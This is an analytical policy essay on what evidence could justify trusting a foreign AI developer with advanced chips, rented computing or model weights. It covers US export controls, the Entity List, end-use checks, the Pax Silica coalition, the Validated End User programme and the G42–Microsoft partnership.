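# What evidence could justify calling a foreign AI developer trustworthy

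## What is being shared, and what could go wrong

Training and running an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and US export law covers most of the chips that are good enough, even those already abroad. A company outside the United States that wants to build such models therefore often needs the US government's permission. That decision usually falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies face a similar decision when they choose whom to sell chips or rent servers to, and whether to let a partner abroad hold a copy of a model. In each case, someone has to judge whether a foreign developer (a company based in another country that trains or runs advanced models) deserves trust.

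Which developers count as foreign depends on the country assessing them. To the French or German government, OpenAI and Google are foreign. Governments that depend on American technology also have reason to ask how far they can rely on it. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted buyers with an American parent company as long as the transactions were reported. The rule took effect three days after it was filed.

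### Chips, rented computing and model weights

A foreign developer can buy chips and have them shipped, rent chips that stay in someone else's data centre, or receive a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Some of these transfers are much easier for the supplier to reverse than others.

Renting is the easiest to stop because the customer reaches the servers over a network and the operator can close the account the same day. For years, US export controls treated renting far more lightly than shipping. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau issued an opinion in January 2009 that placed the supply of computing power through the cloud outside the export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. On Wiley's reading, a data centre in a third country could therefore let a customer use chips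 that it could not have imported without a licence. The Bureau may not fully agree with that reading. In its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the new rule's statements about the legality of some earlier arrangements as contestable.

The November 2026 rule narrows the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Total processing performance is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres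 that work as one linked system. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Closing an account stops further computing, but a developer that has already rented servers for four months to train a model can keep the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, which the US government never enforced, addressed this risk. It would have required cloud providers, in some cases, to ask whether a customer meant to export the model, and then to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

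Shipped chips are harder to get back. The seller can refuse further orders and the government can refuse further licences, but retrieving servers from abroad requires finding them and getting help from whoever governs the place where they are. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The charges are unproven, but they give an idea of how much hardware prosecutors believe can be diverted. The law still applies to some extent after delivery. Morrison Foerster explain that the new rule also applies if a data centre later changes its customers, and that it binds whoever then holds the chips, even if that company had no part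 in the original sale. This gives the government grounds for a penalty but doesn't recover the chips. The loss also matters a little less over time, as chips wear out and newer ones outperform them.

Model weights are a file, and once someone has a copy, nobody can recall it. Whoever has the copy can run the model on any suitable hardware and retrain it, including to remove the refusals its maker built in. The recipient can also make more copies, and the giver may never find out.

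US export law now has a detailed licensing regime for renting out chips, where a mistake is easiest to correct, but no separate category for model weights, the transfer that is hardest to undo. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. The November 2026 rule removed that export category along with most of the rest of the regulation. Developers' commercial interest in keeping their best weights secret presumably still prevents many transfers, but it does not help where a developer wants to share.

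An official therefore needs more evidence in advance to approve sharing weights than to approve renting out servers. Officials can assess a server customer partly during use, because the operator can still act on what it sees, but they have to finish assessing a recipient of weights before the file is sent.

### Four claims inside "trustworthy"

Calling a developer trustworthy usually means making several claims at once, and some can be true while others are false.

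Export officials are most familiar with the claim that the developer will not pass the goods on. This means it will not resell the chips, sublet the servers to a customer who could not have got a licence, or give a copy of the weights to a friend of the company. Passing goods on in these ways is usually called diversion, and most of the export control system exists to prevent it.

A developer must also be able to protect models from theft. An honest company with a badly run network can still lose a model to a foreign intelligence service, which can use the stolen weights just as well as if it had bought them.

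The developer itself could also misuse the technology. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it fears better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, as well as coordinated cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation. A company might do these things by choice, or its government might compel it to. The managers' character matters less under compulsion, because even a well-meaning board may have no lawful way to refuse an order. That is probably one reason the US rule sorts customers by where their headquarters and ultimate parent are located, and gives much less weight to how each has behaved.

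Finally, a developer may be called trustworthy because it tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, and delays or fixes any model that fails. A company could never divert a chip, block every intrusion, refuse every request from its country's military, and still release a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen.

Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. Suppose an American official visits a data centre in Johor, checks the servers' serial numbers against the invoice, and finds every machine in place. That is decent evidence that the company has not resold the hardware. It does not show whether an intruder could copy the weights stored on those machines, whether a ministry has asked to use them, or what tests the company runs before it releases a model. The visit does not even rule out diversion, because an unauthorised customer could be using the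 servers from another country.

### Licences, the Entity List and end-use checks

Three instruments of US export control come up in almost every case of this kind.

A licence permits a particular export. The exporter applies to the Bureau, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure, and the Bureau then records the decision (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2025). The Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking an average of 62 days each.

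Licences often carry conditions, which provide much of the evidence about a buyer. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, covering certain chip exports to China, requires the recipient to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight named places, including China, Iran and Russia. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, but this confirms only that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared and provides no evidence about the buyer. Conditions can also be removed. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO that the Bureau had sometimes dropped agreed conditions without consulting them. The Bureau replied that it had removed only those that were redundant or conflicted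 with standard provisions.

The Entity List takes the opposite approach and names organisations that may not receive specified US goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security states the legal standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. An organisation can therefore be listed for risk alone. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on 23 November 2026, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The ground given in the filing was a significant risk of involvement in diverting advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026); Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. A listing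 records official suspicion, which is sometimes very well founded, but it is not a finding of guilt. It is also not quite a ban, because listed companies can still receive goods under licence. By the Bureau's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the list, while the Bureau granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

An end-use check is a visit by officials to see, before shipment, whether the buyer is real and fit to receive the goods or, after shipment, whether the goods are where they should be and being used as the buyer declared. Officials rate the result "favourable" if they find full compliance, "unfavourable" if they find signs of a violation, and "unverified" if they could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or they could not find it. In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau completed 1,840 checks in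 73 countries, all but 54 after shipment.

The Bureau checks few of these shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that in fiscal year 2024 the Bureau selected 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong for a check, out of about 1.79 million exports of all kinds, or roughly one in ten thousand. The audit also found 23 checks from the preceding five years that the Bureau had approved but never carried out, and its managers learned of them only from the audit. The ratio overstates the problem, because most exports are harmless and need no visit. Still, when a company has no unfavourable check on file, the most likely explanation is that no one has checked it.

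### How much a passed test is worth

A test is useful for deciding whom to trust if a trustworthy developer would pass it much more often than an untrustworthy one. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio, and it matters more for this decision than how demanding the test is. If both kinds of developer would pass equally often, a pass is not evidence of trustworthiness, however many requirements the test has.

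If nearly every company passes a test, passing it is weak evidence that a company is trustworthy. The companies that pass are nearly the same group as those that applied, with about the same share of cheats, so an official who learns that a company passed has little more reason to trust it than she did before. A failure can still be very informative, which is a good reason to keep running the test.

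End-use checks show the difficulty. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) reports that officers carried out 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, rating 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Four in five passed, although the Bureau tries to pick the riskier shipments. Perhaps all of those companies were honest, or perhaps some had notice of the visit and put the goods back on the shelf, since the procedure includes notifying foreign governments or companies of a pending check. We can't tell from the ratings alone, because nobody knows how many diverters are among the 544. Estimating the likelihood ratio would require knowing how often companies later caught diverting goods had earlier received a favourable rating.

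A test can also become less useful as cheats learn how it works. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that exporters search corporate filings and other public records for hidden links between a buyer and restricted companies. This should catch a careless front company, but people who know which records the exporter will search can set up one whose filings look as clean as an honest start-up's.

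Tests also differ in whether they provide evidence of a developer's ability, past behaviour or incentives. If a hired team tries to break into a developer's network and fails, that result bears directly on the risk of theft but hardly at all on whether the developer would sell the weights itself. Past behaviour, such as whether a company kept to the conditions of its earlier licences, is the natural place to look for signs of diversion or careless releases. Incentives depend on who owns the company, what it would gain by cheating, how badly it needs the next shipment of chips, and what its government can order it to do. Membership of an alliance is mostly evidence about incentives, and concerns the government more than the company.

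Evidence about incentives is available even for a company with no history, but a new owner or government can suddenly make it outdated. A good record is more durable evidence, though it counts most when the company had both the chance and a reason to cheat. A developer that has handled 500 chips faultlessly for five years, and now asks for 50,000, may never have held anything a smuggler would pay much for.

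## Trust based on alliance membership

Officials can quickly look up the alliances of a developer's home country, even if the developer has no track record. Since January 2025 the US government has drawn up several country lists that bear on who may have advanced AI technology. The lists include different countries, so a company in Singapore or Warsaw could gain or lose official trust without changing how it works.

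### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted foreign countries into three groups. The top group consisted of 18 close partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could import unlimited advanced chips for use in their own countries. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, whose companies could expect to be refused.

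Most countries were in the middle group, where the rule capped each country's chip imports through 2027 at 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the cap, and a government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Individual companies could also apply for their own authorisations.

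The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. For most buyers, access depended more on the destination than on the entity. But the top group of countries did not match the membership of any alliance. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, and Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, were placed in the middle group with Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. The Bureau was presumably judging how well each country policed its own exports, but a Polish start-up could not change how Washington rated Polish customs. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, immediately objected that the EU offered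 the United States an economic opportunity and posed no security risk.

The rule also required a licence for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted many developers headquartered in the top group of countries. A German company could therefore have received such weights on easier terms than a Polish company with identical security.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US allies had protested against the rule, and it was unclear after the announcement which parts still held. One uncertainty was whether licence requirements covered the subsidiaries of Chinese companies in friendly countries. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that a requirement dating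 from November 2023 still covered them wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement therefore applies to a Chinese company's office in Tokyo, even though Japan is a US ally.

When the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the tiers, it also removed the only provision written specifically to sort recipients of weights by country.

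### What a Pax Silica signature commits a country to

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, in December 2025. Eleven states signed at the launch, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). By the following summer, the coalition had 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

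In the short *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity and economic security, encourage joint projects in everything from minerals refining to frontier models, and support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors". They do not define "trusted". They come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. On diversion, they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology.

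Signing the declaration does not oblige a government to change a law, inspect a data centre or report anything to the other members. Only governments sign, and the declaration does not require any company to be checked before or after signing. The wording also varies slightly between published copies. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a sentence recalling President Trump's call for new economic alliances, but the Lithuanian government's copy does not.

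The declaration does not vet companies, which is reasonable given its founders' aims. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, argues in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that opponents are turning AI supply chains into tools of political coercion, and that American-led systems must become the global default. A coalition with those aims needs members with mines, ports, factories and money. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of the minerals used in chips, joined in June 2026. But it is a mistake to treat membership as a finding that a country's companies are safe to supply.

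Such a signature is weak evidence even about governments, because signing requires so little of them. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and in March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A government that planned to ignore illicit chip shipments through its ports would have had about as much reason to sign as an honest one.

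The State Department has considered making membership in its AI coalition more demanding. In June 2026, 35 economies signed a looser statement on AI opportunity, which commits them to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the department to all 35. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its message as being that they could not belong to both the American coalition and China's rival framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote, without naming China. Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by joining both. Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the text would change first, and the department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents.

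An unnamed US official defended the idea, saying it was hard to see how a country could credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing one. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, calls the result a loyalty test. Both descriptions seem right. An observer learns more from a country's membership in Pax Silica if the country had to give up Chinese projects to stay. That sacrifice shows which side the government has taken, but the letter would not require any country to hire a customs inspector or look inside a data centre.

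Ten governments signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They want to protect sensitive technologies, meaning those whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

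Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation, without the legal obligations of a treaty. Any specific measures depend on later decisions. Agreeing on definitions still helps, since two customs services can hardly look for the same goods until they agree on what those goods are. But the ten governments have not yet agreed on how to tell whether a company protects those goods.

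One Pax Silica project might eventually produce evidence about individual shipments. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, and proposed to spend up to $50 million on it. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and speed up cargo that qualified. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner by 17 November. If built, the system could help customs officers notice a mislabelled crate of servers, but it would provide little evidence about what happens to servers after they are correctly delivered.

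### How allies fared in 2026

In June 2026, the month 35 governments signed their shared vision, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The ban included citizens of allied countries. The government lifted it within three weeks, after Anthropic agreed to safeguards.

Alliance membership did not affect who lost access. The US government restored access after Anthropic changed its own practice, not because allied governments had signed an agreement. Both decisions could take effect quickly because people abroad were using the models on servers that Anthropic could control. A developer in London or Seoul that builds products on American models can also treat the episode as evidence about the United States, because its government cut off customers in allied countries without regard to anything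 they had done.

The next test concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department convened the signing, while the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. The bureau says it requires licences for Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Thailand and Brazil are both formally designated major non-NATO allies of the United States.

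Both judgments of Singapore could be correct. Its government may be a reliable partner while companies registered there smuggle chips. A government spokesperson came close to this position the next day, calling Singapore a trusted hub with a strong rule of law and adding that it did not condone companies "using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). That is a fair account of how a front company exploits a trusted country, by using the reputation that the country's courts and civil service have earned.

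The table compares how the United States has classified six countries on its lists. The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan need licences because they belong to older country groups, and the November rule restored the licence requirements for those groups.

| Country | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Pax Silica, 2026 | Licence for advanced chips by country, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
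| United Kingdom | Top tier | Signed San Francisco Declaration | No |
| Canada | Top tier | Not a member in mid-2026 | No |
| India | Middle tier | Signed San Francisco Declaration | No |
| Singapore | Middle tier | Signed San Francisco Declaration | Yes, unless the buyer is US-owned |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle tier | Signed San Francisco Declaration | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Middle tier | Joined in June | Yes |

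Bean lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of Pax Silica, along with complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Canada is outside the coalition, yet it had no ceiling under the tiers and needs no country licence now, while Singapore is a member and does need the licence. Washington evidently uses something other than Pax Silica membership to decide who may have chips.

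The rule's exemption for American-owned buyers depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how it operates. Digital Realty, an American company with data centres in Singapore, would presumably qualify, while a Singaporean operator with the same physical security, customers and records would have to apply.

It makes sense to treat the two differently, because US prosecutors can subpoena the American parent and seize its assets, and its managers can go to prison. But punishment comes after a violation, and the prospect of it deters only people who expect investigators to notice. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, which is also an American company. The co-founder may yet be acquitted, and the company was a seller, not the kind of buyer the exemption covers.

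### What a reliable home government adds

The case for using country as evidence is stronger than this record suggests. A foreign company's government holds much of what an official needs to know about it, in tax records, company registers and police files that no American can subpoena directly. Allied intelligence services can warn each other about a buyer whose paperwork shows no problems. If the warning comes too late, an extradition treaty and a cooperative court make it more likely that someone is punished for the violation.

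Indonesia and Malaysia, which are not formal US allies, already provide some of this cooperation. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and found server racks with no graphics processors. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips, and whether they had done so legally. An American end-use officer with no powers of search could not easily have done either. Both countries still ended up on the list of risky countries, so their other companies faced a licence requirement despite this help.

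A country designation also gives a government a reason to act against its own companies. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The day after the announcement, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at such companies, "especially data centers", Ang reports. This is a statement of intent, but a letter from the Bureau to one Thai company probably would not have prompted it. Honest companies also have a reason to press their government to catch those that evade the controls, because whole industries suffer when a country loses its standing.

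Sorting by country also takes little work. If companies in Norway or New Zealand rarely divert chips, officials can exempt them and use the time saved to investigate a new trading company that has a rented office and has placed a very large order.

The most serious argument is that a government can force a company to help its intelligence services. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask for that help. A Chinese developer could have honest managers, excellent security and a spotless record, and still have to hand over a model or run a job for the intelligence services. No inspection would reveal this in advance, since there might be nothing to find until the order came.

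Chinese officials and companies dispute this reading. The article covers help "in accordance with the law", and another article requires the agencies to respect human rights. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei has argued that the law neither obliges it to spy nor applies to its subsidiaries abroad. These points would carry more weight if a company could realistically refuse an order and defend the refusal before an independent court. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and because of the duty of secrecy, outsiders would probably never hear that a company had tried to refuse.

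Allied governments also compel companies to hand over data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control under a valid warrant, even if the servers are abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent, though he said it had not happened. American companies can contest such orders, but Yahoo lost when it fought a secret surveillance directive in court in 2007 and 2008, and it could not discuss the case openly for years.

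So China and the United States differ here in degree, although the difference is large. American companies can appeal to judges who sometimes rule against the government, legislators debate the powers in public, and the orders mostly concern communications data. These limits offer little reassurance to a French official who has to decide whether an American developer could withstand pressure from the US government. The official would have to study American law just as an American official studies Chinese law, and alliance membership would answer only part of the question.

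### What the country label misses

Alliance membership can shift the starting estimate of a company's trustworthiness, but it cannot distinguish between two companies in the same country. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of data centre operators in an allied country would divert chips, compared with 10% in another country. That difference is worth knowing. But if the ally has 300 operators, an exemption for the whole country would cover three diverters along with 297 honest companies, without helping officials identify the three. A licence requirement for the other country would burden nine honest operators for each diverter it might stop.

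The estimate also tends to become inaccurate once a rule is based on it, because smugglers can register companies where they like and a new exemption gives them a reason to choose the ally. If ten of them moved there, the ally's rate would rise from one in a hundred to more than four in a hundred, with no change in the government's loyalty or the honest operators' behavior. The headquarters test makes this harder because it still treats a Chinese company's Tokyo subsidiary as Chinese. But the test works only if the exporter can identify the ultimate parent, and a local resident who secretly holds shares for someone else can prevent that.

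Officials have not published enough for outsiders to judge whether the five countries have unusual rates of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) notes that the Bureau did not give its evidence for each country, and that having many data centres or electronics manufacturers does not by itself show that a country tolerates smuggling. Some of the evidence may be classified, but a government that wants to get off the list needs to know what put it there, and the threat of designation is a weak incentive if nobody outside Washington can tell what would lift it.

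The country rule hurts careful and careless companies alike. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data centre boom. An operator in Singapore that has screened every customer for years gets no credit for it under the rule, though it can make its case in a licence application.

A developer's country is an even poorer guide to the other things people mean by trust. Britain's membership of an alliance has almost no bearing on whether a particular British developer encrypts its model weights, limits which employees can copy them, or tests a model for dangerous abilities before release. Allied services may help a company after a break-in, and some governments set security rules, but a foreign spy needs only one badly configured server to get in. If allied developers have weaker security than their American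 suppliers, sharing weights with them because of the alliance would give thieves an easier target.

Basing trust on alliance membership also carries a political risk, because a government that can keep its companies' access by choosing the right coalition has less reason to spend money on inspectors. Kazakhstan's case shows how the incentive could work in practice. Its second signature alarmed Washington, and giving up that signature would presumably satisfy the draft letter whether or not Kazakh customs officers ever opened a container. A country that joined both frameworks would fail even if it inspected every server rack. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising the supply chain. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying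 so, but governments that would rather not choose may find the complaint persuasive.

Opinion inside the member countries is divided. Bean, who writes for ORF America, the US affiliate of an Indian think tank, accepts many of the criticisms of Pax Silica but still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind. This defence is reasonable for a forum, since members who meet regularly can agree on definitions and exchange warnings. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against the coalition over a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. A later Philippine government could side with the protesters and leave the coalition, but the chips already installed there and any model weights that Filipino companies had received would remain.

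## What governments have required of named companies

On paper, the United States has had a procedure since October 2024 for judging a data centre operator abroad on its own records. The Validated End User programme dates from 2007 and at first let approved companies in China and India import controlled American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it to data centres in any country where advanced chip exports require a US licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. Operators in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Turkmenistan could apply, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024).

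### What an applicant discloses

An applicant first describes its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments or armed forces. It must also disclose business or corporate links to organisations on the Entity List or a similar list of military buyers. The operator then names its current and expected customers, unless a law forbids it.

The section on physical security describes each site that will hold the chips, how the operator guards it and which employees may enter. The applicant also describes its network architecture, names its service providers, and submits plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting, activity logs and incident response. A cloud company also explains how it controls its tenants' access. Another document states how much computing power each intended use needs, which can help officials notice an order far too large for the business described.

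The rule's binding text requires a plan to keep Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors out of the data centre, while the Bureau's introduction refers only to "prohibited" technology and vendors. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a statement accepting the programme's conditions, including visits by American officials. The company's home government must also assure Washington that the technology will be safe and secure, so an operator whose government won't cooperate has little chance of approval.

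A company that meant to divert chips could hire the same consultants as an honest one and submit an equally good security plan. The customer list is harder to fake, because officials can compare it with company registers, intelligence reports and, later, the data centre's logs. The requirement to agree to inspections probably deters some applicants with something to hide, but it may also deter honest operators whose customers value secrecy. The application form has no question about whether a company that trains models tests them for dangerous abilities.

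### Review, reports and withdrawal

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the programme, officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review each application. They look at the company's record under US export controls, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent misuse of its computing power, and may visit before they decide. They also consider, as one factor among several, how well the host country controls its own exports.

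A successful applicant receives a letter listing the goods it may import and the conditions attached. The conditions could include barring anyone who works for a company on the Entity List, or limiting the computing power that customers from certain countries may use. The applicant may use the chips only at its own approved sites. It cannot sell them to others in the country, and it needs separate permission to send them abroad.

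The operator must report every 15 January and 15 July. Each report lists the controlled goods the operator holds, when they arrived and who received them, and describes how the operator is using its computing power and what each customer does with it. This is much more information than an ordinary end-use check provides, but the operator writes the reports itself, so officials have to examine the underlying records to catch a false one. The rule provides for "periodic" reviews but sets no minimum number.

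The Bureau of Industry and Security can revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. In 2025 it removed three chip factories in China from the older part of the programme: Intel's former plant in Dalian and those of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The Bureau said this closed a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, and did not accuse the factories of diverting anything. Samsung and SK Hynix later received annual licences instead.

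An outsider therefore can't treat a withdrawal as proof of misconduct. An operator also has less reason to spend years building a clean record if a change of policy can cancel its status. Outsiders learn even less from refusals, because the Bureau publishes a list of approved companies but not rejected ones. A rejected applicant can still seek ordinary licences, which is fair to the company, but its other suppliers don't learn that four departments had doubts about it.

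### Whether anyone got in

The Bureau expected about ten applications. The list of approved companies it printed with the 2024 rule contained chipmakers and equipment suppliers in China and a General Electric business in India. It included no data centres, as expected on the programme's first day, and no approval of a data centre operator appears to have become public since. The programme is useful for showing what American officials wanted to know, but there is no public record of officials using it to catch a bad operator or clear a good one.

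Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which sorted countries into tiers, replaced the single data centre approval with two kinds. Companies from the United States or a top-tier country could seek Universal status, a single authorisation that would have covered their data centres in most of the world. In return, they would have had to keep most of their computing power at home or in allied countries. National status was also open to companies from middle-tier countries. It would have let each holder buy the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips for one country by the end of 2027, more than six times the ordinary cap for the whole country.

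The Bureau was willing to accept promises from companies with no track record. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy of the regulations as they stood in August 2026, shows that an applicant needed either a "demonstrated track record" or a "credible plan" for meeting security standards, obeying export law and respecting human rights. New companies could not have qualified without the second option, but a plan shows only that a company knows what it should do. The Census Bureau created customs codes for the two kinds of approval, announced in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), but the government then declined to enforce the rule.

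In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the tier rule's regulatory changes, which should end Universal and National status. The 2024 programme has probably survived in its original form, because it is older than the tier rule and the summary of the November rule does not list it among the things being abolished. However, the November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the programme, so a company would want the Bureau's confirmation before applying. If the 2024 wording does apply again, operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have become eligible, because exports of advanced chips to those countries now need licences.

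### G42 and Microsoft

The US government has negotiated with individual companies outside the programme, and its dealings with G42 are the best documented. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi that builds data centres and trains models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

G42 had used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's developer. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. G42 said the following month that it had sold its Chinese investments.

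Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reports the same sum. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. Press reports at the time said that the companies had discussed the deal in detail with the Biden administration, and that the deal also required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

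The companies backed the investment with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, it appears to bind the two companies, which drew it up in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says it covers physical and network security, export controls and customer screening, but the companies have not published the full text. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and take disputes to arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. He also said that a later phase of the partnership might involve exporting model weights. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing.

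Microsoft has staff and equipment on site, so it can see far more than an American official who visits occasionally. It also has a good reason to look, because it could lose export licences well beyond Abu Dhabi in a scandal over diverted chips. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so if it discovered a minor breach, it would have a strong commercial reason to settle it quietly. Arbitration is usually confidential, so Microsoft could fine its partner without customers or members of Congress hearing of it.

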